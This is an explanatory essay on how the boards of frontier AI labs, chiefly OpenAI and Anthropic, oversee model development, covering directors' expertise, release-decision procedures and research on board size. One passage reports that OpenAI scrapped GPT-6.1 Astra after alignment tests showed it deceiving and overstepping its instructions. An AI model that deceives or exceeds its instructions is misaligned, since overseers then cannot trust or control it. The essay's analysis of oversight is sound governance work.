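# What board size and expertise an AI lab needs to oversee frontier development

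## What does an AI lab's board do, and what must it judge?

A board of directors holds final authority over a company. Shareholders normally elect the directors. The directors hire and, if necessary, fire the chief executive, set that person's pay, and approve the company's largest decisions. They do not run the company day to day. At most large companies, the majority are outside directors, who are neither executives nor employees and who depend on information from management between meetings.

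That dependence is a particular problem at a frontier AI lab, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains the most capable AI models. Both companies have written a public mission into their legal structure and expect directors to hold management to it. A mission-protecting board must put such a mission ahead of profit when the two conflict, at least on safety. Its directors therefore have to recognize those conflicts, but most of what they know about a model comes from the managers who built it and want to sell it. The number of directors a lab needs, and what they should know, depend on what they have to judge.

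### Monitoring, advising and the mission

Directors advise management on its decisions, for instance by bringing experience of a market the company wants to enter. They also monitor management, and correct or replace it when necessary. Graham, Hazarika and Narasimhan (2011), in *Corporate Governance, Debt, and Investment Policy during the Great Depression*, argue that large companies with many lines of business need more advice and so gain more from extra directors, but that each added director makes the board harder to coordinate. Advising and monitoring can conflict, because a director who urged management to build a product is badly placed to ask later whether it is too dangerous to sell.

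Directors of an ordinary company may consider the public good, but they generally have to justify doing so by the long-run interests of shareholders. Three legal devices loosen this requirement, and the labs combine them.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. In Delaware, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against that benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. This lets a board favour the mission but doesn't require it to. How far a board may go is debatable. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* argued that Anthropic's directors could fire the chief executive while openly expecting a massive loss of shareholder value, and still win in court, if they had weighed shareholders' interests through a reasonable process. This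 is a forum opinion, offered in response to a narrower reading attributed to Anthropic's general counsel.

A controlling nonprofit goes further, because it has no shareholders and its directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's public benefit corporation in this way. According to the *Sept 2026 update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that watches OpenAI's restructuring, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions, and may not weigh stockholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the foundation's board, oversees safety across the company and "supposedly", in the group's word, can halt a release. Much depends on who decides whether a decision is about safety, because management could present a launch date as a commercial matter,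 a safety matter or both.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has five members with no financial stake. According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, they can select and remove a share of the board that grows over time to a majority. The directors they pick still owe the balanced duties of a public benefit corporation, but they need to keep the trust members' confidence.

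None of this gives a director any information, so even one with a perfect legal mandate may have no idea what a model can do.

### Five judgments

A frontier lab's board faces five recurring questions:

- Has a model crossed a danger threshold?
- Do the safeguards reduce the risk enough?
- Should the company release the model?
- Should staff go on training it, or use it inside the lab?
- What should the company do after an incident?

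Management's answer to the threshold question is a capability claim, a statement about what the model can or cannot do, and its answer on safeguards is a safety claim. The other three questions depend on these two claims.

OpenAI had to answer all five within about eight weeks in 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for three kinds of capability that could cause severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two levels, High and Critical. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, even if no one plans to release it. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model equipped with tools can find unknown flaws in many well-defended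 real systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model then in development, might be Critical. The company was already dealing with a cyberattack involving its models on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety.

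On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that further tests showed Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release, with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity. Late that month, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reported that the model had done badly on alignment tests. It deceived more than earlier models and overstepped its instructions more readily while pursuing a task.

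From "might be Critical" to public release took 27 days. A board that met once a quarter could have missed the whole sequence.

The safeguards question was also difficult, because the 2025 framework contained no standard for Critical safeguards and required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified one. Anyone judging Astra's protections therefore had no standard set in advance to compare them with. The question about internal use is the easiest for directors to overlook, because there is no launch date to put it on an agenda. OpenAI's published account of the August pause does not mention its board.

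### From the test team to the board

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company said in August 2026 it would revise, describes the steps in a release decision. At almost every step, someone chooses what the next person will see.

1. Testers run automated evaluations on the model. Someone has already picked the tests, the version of the model and the amount of effort spent coaxing out its best performance. OpenAI itself treats one round of such coaxing as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a low score can mean a weak model or a weak test.
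2. Staff compile the scores, with "any noteworthy observations", into a Capabilities Report. Here the evidence shrinks most. Transcripts and odd failures stay behind unless somebody finds them noteworthy.
3. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reads the report. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive" such as expert attempts to misuse the model or tests by an outside assessor. If the automated scores stay below preset marks, the group may stop there. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and the chair.
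4. For a model over the line, staff write a Safeguards Report on the ways harm could come about, the evidence for each protection, the remaining risk and the limits of the information. The advisory group then recommends a course. It may ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence but need not.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the go or no-go decision and accepts whatever risk remains. Leadership can also decide without the advisory group.
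6. The board's safety committee receives "visibility into processes". It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. In 2024, in OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the company added that its leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases.

So the directors hear a summary of summaries from the people whose decision they are supposed to check. This can mislead them even if everyone is honest. No director could read every transcript, and each summary is reasonable on its own. But the early summaries leave out the details most likely to change a director's mind, such as how hard the testers tried and which results puzzled them. The framework also doesn't require the board to agree before release. The board can reverse a decision, but that power helps only if directors suspect a problem.

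Directors also need to know who the testers are, and in OpenAI's case even this has been disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Anthropic follows a different process. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), specialists draft a Risk Report on the company's models and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, send the report and the internal criticism to the board and the trust only after making the final decision, which they send too. These reports appear every three to six months rather than with each new model, although Anthropic also publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable one.

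Because the board learns of decisions after they are made, it is in much the same position as OpenAI's board. But the attached criticism is a real improvement, because directors can see where staff disagreed with management's conclusion. Directors also receive quarterly updates on staff reports of possible violations. The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report themselves in one case, when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' models already posing similar risks.

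In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund found that the policy's new transparency measures still relied largely on self-reporting. They suggested that Anthropic could require board sign-off before deploying models above a certain capability level, which they thought would be relatively little burden. Anthropic has not added this requirement, but it did amend the policy in April 2026. The policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026) shows that the trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, which gives the trust, at least, a source of judgment outside management.

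### What credible evaluation requires

A board can credibly evaluate a claim about a model if its directors can understand the claim, obtain evidence that management did not choose, reach their own judgment, and enforce it.

To understand the claim "this model is below the Critical threshold for cybersecurity", a director has to know that the threshold concerns attacks without human help against many well-defended systems, and that failing a test with poor tools does not show that a model lacks the ability. Evidence that management did not choose could include the raw results, a private conversation with a tester, or a test by an assessor the board hired. A separate judgment requires that the directors could have reached a different conclusion and would have said so, which is more than finding no fault in the briefing. Enforcing that judgment takes both the legal power to delay or stop a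 release and the cooperation of executives and staff. For example, OpenAI's directors fired their chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within days.

None of these abilities can replace another. A board with the power to reverse a release will not use it without evidence of its own, and an expert researcher who has no vote can only advise.

### How researchers measure monitoring

Any estimate of the board an AI lab needs has to draw on economists' decades of research on boards. Economists cannot directly observe boards monitoring management, so they look for indirect evidence of it. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2010) surveys research that includes studies of chief executive turnover, earnings manipulation and company value.

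The turnover test asks whether boards fire chief executives who do badly. Researchers fit something like

probability of dismissal = a + b × performance + c × board trait + d × (performance × board trait)

where the trait might be a majority of outside directors. If b and d are both negative, bad results raise the chance of dismissal everywhere, and raise it more on boards with the trait.

Researchers test for manipulated earnings by estimating the accruals, the part of reported profit that has not yet arrived as cash, that a company of that kind would normally show. They treat an unusual gap as a sign that managers manipulated the figures. A restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, is more direct evidence but rarer. Return on assets is profit divided by total assets. Tobin's Q is market value divided by the replacement cost of assets, so a company worth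 $30 billion with assets that would cost $20 billion to replace has a Q of 1.5.

Most of these measure how well a board serves shareholders, so a board that protects a mission can do its job and still score badly. For example, scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra meant giving up a planned product, which counts against whoever made that decision if they are judged by return on assets.

The earnings measures apply best to AI labs because they test whether directors catch managers who misreport. Labs can also be tempted to misreport. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 partly because crossing a threshold under the old version would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. A finance chief near a profit target has a similar incentive. Unlike threshold declarations, however, financial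 accounts have settled standards and a legally required outside audit, and missing cash is eventually discovered.

Nearly all of this research is also hard to interpret because companies choose their own boards. If firms with small boards turn out to be worth more, small boards may monitor better, or simple, profitable firms may just prefer them. Graham and colleagues give the example of a bad chief executive who destroys value and also fills a large board with cronies. Large boards would then be correlated with lower value even though the executive caused the loss.

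To get around this, they followed American industrial companies from 1926 to 1941, reasoning that firms had fitted their boards to the prosperous 1920s and could not rebuild them quickly when the Depression struck. Between 1930 and 1938, larger boards were associated with higher Tobin's Q in complex firms and lower Q in simple ones. There was no relation before or after that period. Companies whose boards suited their type were also more likely to replace the president after poor results. A single hidden flaw in management is unlikely to have opposite effects in the two kinds of firm, and only during the slump, so the crony explanation looks weak here. But the Depression hit every company at once, and boards were not assigned at random. A law that forces only some companies to change their boards provides a cleaner natural experiment, and studies of such laws deserve more weight than plain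 correlations.

No study appears to have measured how board composition relates to AI safety outcomes. Such a study would be hard to do because there are only a handful of frontier labs, and founders or bodies they chose shaped each lab's board. The corporate findings are therefore more useful as evidence of how directors behave, such as whether outsiders learn enough to object, than as estimates of how much safer a given board would make a lab. Safety outcomes are also hard to define. Counting published incidents would be misleading, because a vigilant board may push its lab to find and disclose more of them, making the lab look less safe than one whose directors never asked about incidents.

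## Who sits on the boards of the leading AI labs?

There are few enough frontier labs to discuss their directors by name. This section mostly covers OpenAI and Anthropic because both expect their directors to protect a mission. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI labs and SpaceX's AI business answer to the boards of much larger companies, and those boards have no such duty.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has two boards with mostly the same members. The OpenAI Foundation, the controlling nonprofit, has 11 directors. Nine of them are also the voting directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints every member of the company's board, so investors appoint none.

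Until July 2026 the foundation had eight directors, and the only OpenAI executive among them was Sam Altman, the chief executive. The Information lists the other jobs that several of the outside directors hold. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, co-founded Sierra, a company that sells AI customer-service agents. Adam D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Adebayo Ogunlesi runs the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners and is a senior managing director at BlackRock. Sue Desmond-Hellmann used to lead the Gates Foundation, and Nicole Seligman was Sony's general counsel.

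The other two have backgrounds closer to the safety questions. Paul Nakasone is a retired general who led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, so he has experience relevant to the cybersecurity threshold that Astra crossed. Zico Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and has published research on attacks that defeat language models' safeguards. He chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Nakasone also sits on it. But Kolter has no vote on the company's board, as Inside Philanthropy pointed out in its profile of the directors.

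In July the OpenAI Foundation added two bank chiefs to both boards. David Vélez is the founder, chairman and chief executive of Nubank, Latin America's largest digital bank. Robin Vince is chairman and chief executive of BNY, a financial services company. The foundation presented them as leaders who combine innovation with "disciplined governance". Vince was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, so he is the closest to a professional risk manager on either board, though the risks he managed were financial. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected the appointments to a stock market debut that OpenAI might attempt in 2027. The possible debut is a plausible reason to appoint two bankers, but it has little to do with testing models.

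The next appointment, of Paul Christiano, was very different. OpenAI announced on September 9, the week after Astra's release, that he was joining the foundation's board and its safety committee. Christiano led alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. While there, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He then worked for the US government on evaluating frontier models, including abilities that bear on national security, and few people have more direct experience of checking claims about what models can do.

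He is keeping his government post as a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation says that in that role he will stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI and all model evaluations. OpenAI gains an evaluator, but these restrictions mean the government loses some of his work.

According to the OpenAI foundation's announcement, Christiano is joining the foundation's board but is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, as Kolter is. Such an observer can normally attend meetings and read the board's papers. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported instead that he was joining both boards. Christiano's appointment fits OpenAI's plan for a second director who, like Kolter, would sit only on the foundation's board.

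Under this arrangement, OpenAI's two directors with research backgrounds in machine learning can vote at the foundation and on its safety committee, but not on the company's own board. None of the nine people who can vote on that board has a research background in the field. Several of them know software well. Taylor and D'Angelo have both built technology companies and would probably follow a technical briefing more easily than most directors, but neither made a career of studying how models fail.

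Only Altman and D'Angelo remain from OpenAI's six-person board of November 2023. That board did have a leading machine learning researcher as a voting member, Ilya Sutskever, but he was also the company's chief scientist.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's board has seven seats. Before the company sold shares to the public in November 2026, three different groups filled them. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, matched each director to the group that chose them, as of October 7:

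- Common shareholders chose Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, who also chairs the board. Both are co-founders.
- Preferred shareholders, meaning the outside investors whose shares carried votes, chose Yasmin Razavi, who works at the venture capital firm Spark Capital.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust chose Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.
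- The seventh seat, which the trust also fills, was vacant.

Anthropic did not say who chose Liddell, but loops inferred by elimination that the trust did. The inference looks safe, because when Narasimhan joined in the spring, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now made up a majority of the board. The board had seven directors at the time, and the trust could have chosen four of them only if Liddell was one.

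The majority did not last long. Jay Kreps, a software engineer who co-founded the data company Confluent and whom the trust had put on the board in 2024, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him as of October 7. That left three directors whom the trust had chosen and three whom it had not. Under the corporate charter then in force, as loops reads it, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest in the vote. So for at least four months, although the trust formally had four of the seven seats, its directors could not outvote the others even if they all agreed. No vote is publicly known to have split along those lines.

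Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of the share sale, gives the trust the power to elect a majority of the "authorized" members of the board. This term counts every seat, including vacant ones.

The share sale changed who fills the other three seats. A company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders now holds a single special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article credited jointly to a bot, draws on the final prospectus to explain that this vote elects three directors, so the founders can fill all three seats by themselves, including the one investors used to control. The trust still elects the other four directors, although one of those seats needs an additional approval. Amazon and Google hold 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, but their shares carry no vote on general matters.

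The founders' block also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempt such companies from the requirement that most directors be independent. The exemption matters less than it would elsewhere, provided the trust fills its four seats with independent people.

Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, is the only machine learning researcher among these directors, but the board exists to check his decisions. Daniela Amodei has managed safety and policy teams but isn't a researcher.

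Narasimhan has perhaps the most relevant experience of the outside directors. Anthropic credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. A drug company has to use trial data to persuade a sceptical regulator that its product is safe enough to sell, so he has spent years around safety claims that others would test. However, he was on the side making those claims, and he runs Novartis full time and sits on the boards of a university, a medical school and a trade association.

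Liddell has worked mainly in finance and government, including as deputy White House chief of staff in President Trump's first term. When he joined the board, Anthropic emphasised his experience running large organisations and his record in governance. He is also a director of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a nuclear fusion company, and chairs an environmental foundation in New Zealand.

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI risk and governance at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024, when Kreps joined.

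### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Because the trustees choose most of Anthropic's directors, what they know affects whom they look for. The trust has five seats and, when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November, four trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, is chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity.
- Richard Fontaine is chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
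- Ben Bernanke, who joined in July 2026, chaired the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis and won a Nobel prize for research on banks and financial crises.
- Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October, is a Harvard astrophysicist.

The empty seat had belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. He became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, moving from overseeing the company to helping manage it. Another seat was open at the same time, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that Stubbs filled it. Just before he joined, three trustees held the power to pick most of the board of Anthropic, which was about to go public.

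Stubbs is the first physicist on the trust. He helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. He is not an AI researcher, but he uses AI in his own research and has written about how hard it is to reproduce results when a model can answer the same question differently each time. The same problem arises in testing models, which suggests he would know what to ask about evaluation scores.

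In announcing Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) stressed his understanding of how economies react to disruption. That expertise should help with questions about jobs and growth, but it won't help much in deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold for biological weapons.

Anthropic's registration statement describes the trust as having expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". Fontaine, Bernanke and Shah cover the last three, but it is less clear who covers AI safety. Paul Christiano, the researcher who joined OpenAI's foundation in September 2026, covered it as one of the five original trustees. He left the trust in 2024 to work for the government, and none of the current trustees has a comparable background.

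Existing trustees elect new ones by majority vote for one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. They give the board's nominating committee advance notice, and Anthropic says they choose "in consultation" with the company, which has no vote. Loops complained in October that the agreement governing the trust was still secret, as was a voting agreement that might restrict which directors the trust can pick.

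### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX

The boards that oversee the other three developers also oversee advertising, social networks and rockets, so even very capable directors can spend only part of their board time on frontier models.

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had ten directors after its 2025 annual meeting, and several had deep knowledge of computing. John Hennessy, the chair, is a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for work on processor design. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, were also on the board, and Brin had returned to hands-on work on the Gemini models. But Page and Brin controlled a majority of the votes, so the directors who knew most about the technology were not outsiders checking on management. Below the board, Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council, the latter led by DeepMind co-founder Shane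 Legg. Both councils review models and risks, and both consist of the company's own staff.

Meta's board was larger, with 15 members in the spring of 2025. Mark Zuckerberg chairs it and controls most of the votes. The outside directors included technology founders such as Patrick Collison of Stripe and Drew Houston of Dropbox, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, but no machine learning researcher. Meta's 2025 safety framework left decisions about risky models to company leaders. The separate Oversight Board that Meta created reviews decisions about what users may post and has no authority to decide whether a model is safe to release.

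SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs and controls, took over his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. SpaceX's long-serving directors include its president, Gwynne Shotwell, and early investors such as Antonio Gracias. Their expertise is in rockets and finance. Before the takeover, xAI's best-known source of outside safety advice was Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and advised xAI but did not sit on its board.

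### The boards side by side

The table covers the bodies that oversee OpenAI and Anthropic. People count as having research experience only if they have done or led research in machine learning or AI safety, so running a software company does not qualify. The last column leaves out part-time posts. It also leaves out Nakasone's work at his Vanderbilt University institute and Christiano's government role, because it is unclear how many hours they require.

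| Body | Size | Lab executives | Chosen by investors | Outsiders | With research experience | Outsiders with another full-time job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation board | 11 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 (Kolter, Christiano) | 6 |
| OpenAI Group board | 9, plus 2 observers | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 with a vote | 5 |
| Anthropic board (October 2026, before the share sale) | 7 seats, 6 filled | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 (Dario Amodei) | 2 |
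| Long-Term Benefit Trust (November 2026) | 5 seats, 4 filled | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The two company boards have 15 voting members in total. Only one of them, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, has research experience in machine learning or AI safety. The only two outsiders with such experience, Kolter and Christiano, vote only at OpenAI's foundation. Most of the other outsiders have led large organisations. Of the 18 outsiders across all four bodies, 11 have another full-time job.

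## How large should a monitoring board be?

The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic have between seven and 11 seats, which is an ordinary size. *Does Board Size Matter?* (Jenter, Schmid and Urban, 2023) cites research in which the average board of an American public company shrank from 11 directors to nine after the 1950s, even as companies grew much larger. American companies with more than ten directors are also much more likely to cut that number than to raise it. Companies seem to see some drawback in large boards. If it is weaker monitoring, an AI lab should worry about it too, but if it is only lower returns for shareholders, it may matter less to directors whose job is to protect a mission.

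### What another director brings and costs

An extra director brings more knowledge and time. An eighth member might understand biological weapons when the other seven do not, or have time to question the people who tested a model. In *Determinants of the Size and Structure of Corporate Boards*, Lehn, Patro and Zhao (2008) regard the members' greater combined knowledge as the main advantage of a large board, and think it helps with both advice and monitoring.

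The costs of a larger board come from having to work together. In *A Modest Proposal for Improved Corporate Governance*, Lipton and Lorsch (1992) drew on their experience as a corporate lawyer and a Harvard business professor. The typical board they knew met fewer than eight times a year, and its directors rarely spent a full working day together around each meeting. Management's reports and formalities took up too much of that time. Once a board has more than ten members, they argued, too little time is left for everyone to express a view, and directors come to believe they aren't supposed to. Boardroom manners already discouraged criticism of management, so this gave directors with doubts another reason to keep quiet. Lipton and Lorsch preferred a board of eight or nine.

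The economist Michael Jensen set the limit lower in 1993, at seven or eight, and added that a chief executive can control a larger board more easily. Lehn and colleagues treat both limits as assertions. The limits are guesses that experienced people made before the data came.

One difficulty with a large board is that directors have more colleagues to consult privately. A director who doubts a safety claim has to find out who else doubts it, preferably before a meeting that the chief executive attends. That could take 15 phone calls on a board of 16, compared with six on a board of seven.

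Free-riding is a separate problem, and it can arise even when everyone gets along. Harris and Raviv (2005), in *A Theory of Board Control and Size*, built a model of it. Outside directors start out ignorant of some fact that matters to a decision. Each of them can put in an amount of effort e, at a personal cost, and then learns the fact with probability e. Whoever learns it tells the other outsiders, so the outsiders need only one informed member. With n outsiders, the chance that at least one finds out is

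1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Suppose the board needs to learn that the test team had only two days to get the best performance out of an AI model. If five directors each have a 30% chance of discovering this, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. With ten directors making the same effort, the chance is 97%. But each of the ten can reasonably hope that somebody else will do the reading, and if they all halve their effort, the chance falls to 80%, slightly worse than with five. Harris and Raviv describe the outcome as more "heads" but less informed ones. Their model predicts that effort falls as the board grows, though not that it halves, so the best size depends on how hard the fact is to learn. The model also assumes that an informed director speaks up, which is optimistic if Lipton and Lorsch are right that boardroom manners discourage it.

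Charu Raheja's 2005 model addresses a different problem, which is how outside directors get information. Executives on the board compete to succeed the chief executive, so they have a reason to tell the outsiders about a bad project. Adding executives makes such disclosures more common but gives management more influence over the decision. Adding outsiders offsets that influence but makes it harder for the outsiders to coordinate. The best board therefore varies from firm to firm. In practice, though, executives rarely inform on their boss, and those who do tend to suffer for it. The labs' boards also have few executives who could. The only one on OpenAI's boards is the chief executive himself, and the two on Anthropic's board are brother and sister.

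### When more votes help

A larger board can be more accurate simply because it has more votes. The 18th-century French mathematician Condorcet worked out when this happens. If each of n directors is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the chance that a majority is right is the sum of

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every k larger than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k directors from n. For five directors who are each right 60% of the time, this gives 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵, or about 68%. The table compares that gain with the costs of coordination. It assumes that management leaves the whole two hours to the directors, which is optimistic.

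| Directors | Pairs | Minutes each in a two-hour discussion | Majority right, if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 24 | 68% | 32% |
| 7 | 21 | 17 | 71% | 29% |
| 9 | 36 | 13 | 73% | 27% |
| 11 | 55 | 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 15 | 105 | 8 | 79% | 21% |

Going from five directors to 11 adds about seven percentage points of accuracy but cuts each director's speaking time by more than half. The gain also depends on directors being right more than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, every added director makes the board less accurate. Directors could easily be that bad at judging capability claims, because ignorance alone would leave them near 50% and a briefing that omits unfavorable results would pull them below it.

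Independence matters even more. If all the directors follow one management briefing that is right 60% of the time, the board is right 60% of the time whether it has five members or 15. On a board of 11, six directors who follow the briefing are enough to decide the result. If only four follow it and seven judge for themselves, the board is right about 65% of the time, which is still less often than a board of five independent directors. So a lab with seven directors would probably gain more from giving them a second source of evidence than from appointing four more people to hear the same briefing.

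The calculation also treats both kinds of mistake as equal. Wrongly delaying a safe model loses the lab some revenue, but wrongly clearing a dangerous one may contribute to a catastrophe, so a lab might accept lower overall accuracy to avoid clearing a dangerous model.

### What the correlations show

Empirical work on board size grew rapidly after *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors* (Yermack, 1996), which studied 452 large American industrial companies between 1984 and 1991. Companies with larger boards had lower Tobin's Q, even after adjusting for company size, industry, growth opportunities and insider shareholdings. Their chief executives were also less likely to lose their jobs after bad results, which is closer to a direct measure of monitoring than Tobin's Q is. An earlier version, *The Superior Performance of Companies with Small Boards of Directors*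 (Yermack, 1994), used 792 companies and found that Tobin's Q fell as board size rose from four to ten directors, then levelled off. Most of the labs' boards fall within that range.

*Larger Board Size and Decreasing Firm Value in Small Firms* (Eisenberg, Sundgren and Wells, 1998) looked for the same pattern among 879 small Finnish firms. The median firm had three directors and assets of about $800,000. Profitability relative to the industry fell steadily as boards grew from two members to six. Owners usually run firms this small, so a powerful chief executive exploiting a divided board is an unlikely explanation. Eisenberg and colleagues suggested that communication and coordination problems might begin at much smaller board sizes than Jensen or Lipton and Lorsch had supposed.

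The Finnish estimate is suspiciously large, though. Even its most conservative version implies that adding a fourth director lowers return on assets by about 11 percentage points, when a typical firm in the sample earned 13%, as Bennedsen, Kongsted and Nielsen (2006) calculated in *The Causal Effect of Board Size*. They argued that the Finnish study had confused the effect of a larger board with the effect of belonging to a business group, which itself lowers performance.

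Bennedsen and colleagues studied 6,850 Danish firms. To isolate the effect of board size on profits, they needed a factor that affected profits only by making boards larger, and they used the number of the chief executive's adult children. Chief executives with more adult children had larger boards because relatives took some of the seats. The study found no effect of size among boards of three to five, and a small harmful effect driven by boards of six or more. This method is better than comparing raw averages, but it measures the effect of adding the chief executive's relatives, and a lab would presumably recruit extra directors in other ways.

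The relationship is negative on average, but it also varies between companies. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008), in *Boards*, found that Tobin's Q rose with board size in complex companies (those that were large, diversified or heavily indebted) and fell in simple ones, mainly because of the number of outside directors. In research-heavy companies, Tobin's Q also rose with the share of insiders.

A frontier lab is complex, but the kind of complexity matters. *Board Size and Firm Complexity* (Loughran, McDonald and Yang, 2025) measured complexity by counting 53 words, such as "lawsuit", "derivatives" and "worldwide", in American companies' annual reports from 1995 to 2022. It sorted the words into six groups and covered over 75,000 firm-years (one firm-year is one company observed for one year). Companies whose reports used many financial or legal terms tended to have smaller boards, while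 those with complicated accounting, hedging, international business or organisational structures tended to have larger ones. On average, larger boards went with lower company value, measured by Tobin's Q, but the relation was more favourable in companies with complex accounting, hedging or organisation, and less favourable in those with complex finances.

None of the six groups covers technical complexity, so a lab has to reason by analogy. Loughran and colleagues suggest that financial and legal questions favour small boards because such questions are specialised and confidential, and need close oversight more than broad advice. Deciding whether a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws has all of these features. But OpenAI also sells products around the world through a company that a nonprofit controls, and this sort of complexity is associated with larger boards. The two findings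 are compatible if a fairly large board oversees the business and a few of its members examine the models.

Fast-growing, research-heavy companies generally choose small boards. *The determinants of board structure* (Linck, Netter and Yang, 2008) found this pattern in data on nearly 7,000 American firms from 1990 to 2004. Lehn and colleagues compare Genentech, a biotechnology company with seven directors in 2007, with Honeywell, a slower-growing manufacturer that had 12 directors but was worth much less. They give two reasons for the difference. A company in a volatile market has to decide quickly, and its managers are hard to monitor, so each director needs a large enough share of the responsibility to make the work worthwhile. Both reasons apply to a frontier lab, and seven busy people can meet at short notice more easily than 15.

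But companies' choices are weak evidence of what a mission needs. Managers may like a small board because it asks fewer questions. The link between board size and profit also may not be causal. In Harris and Raviv's model, board size has no effect on profit, but both depend on other factors, such as the value of outside directors' knowledge, which can produce the same correlation Yermack found. Lehn and colleagues followed 82 American companies from 1935 to 2000 and found no robust relation between size and performance after controlling for the factors that determine board size. Their sample includes only companies that survived all 65 years, so it may leave out the worst boards. Even so, a lab cannot use these correlations to decide how many directors to appoint.

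### The German experiment

The best evidence comes from a German law that forces some companies to have larger boards than they want. Large German companies have a management board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the management board. The supervisory board may examine any company document and can insist on approving major transactions. Since 1976 it has needed at least 12 members in companies with 2,000 to 10,000 employees in Germany, 16 in those with up to 20,000, and 20 in larger ones. A company that passes 10,000 employees must therefore find four more directors, even if little else about it has changed.

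Jenter and colleagues compared companies on either side of the 10,000-employee line between 1987 and 2016. Their main sample covered 454 firm-years from 67 companies with 7,500 to 12,500 German employees. The median board had 12 members below the line and 16 above it. Return on assets, measured two years later, dropped by 2 to 3 percentage points at the line, compared with a sample average of about 7%. Tobin's Q dropped by about 0.20 at that line, compared with an average of 1.35.

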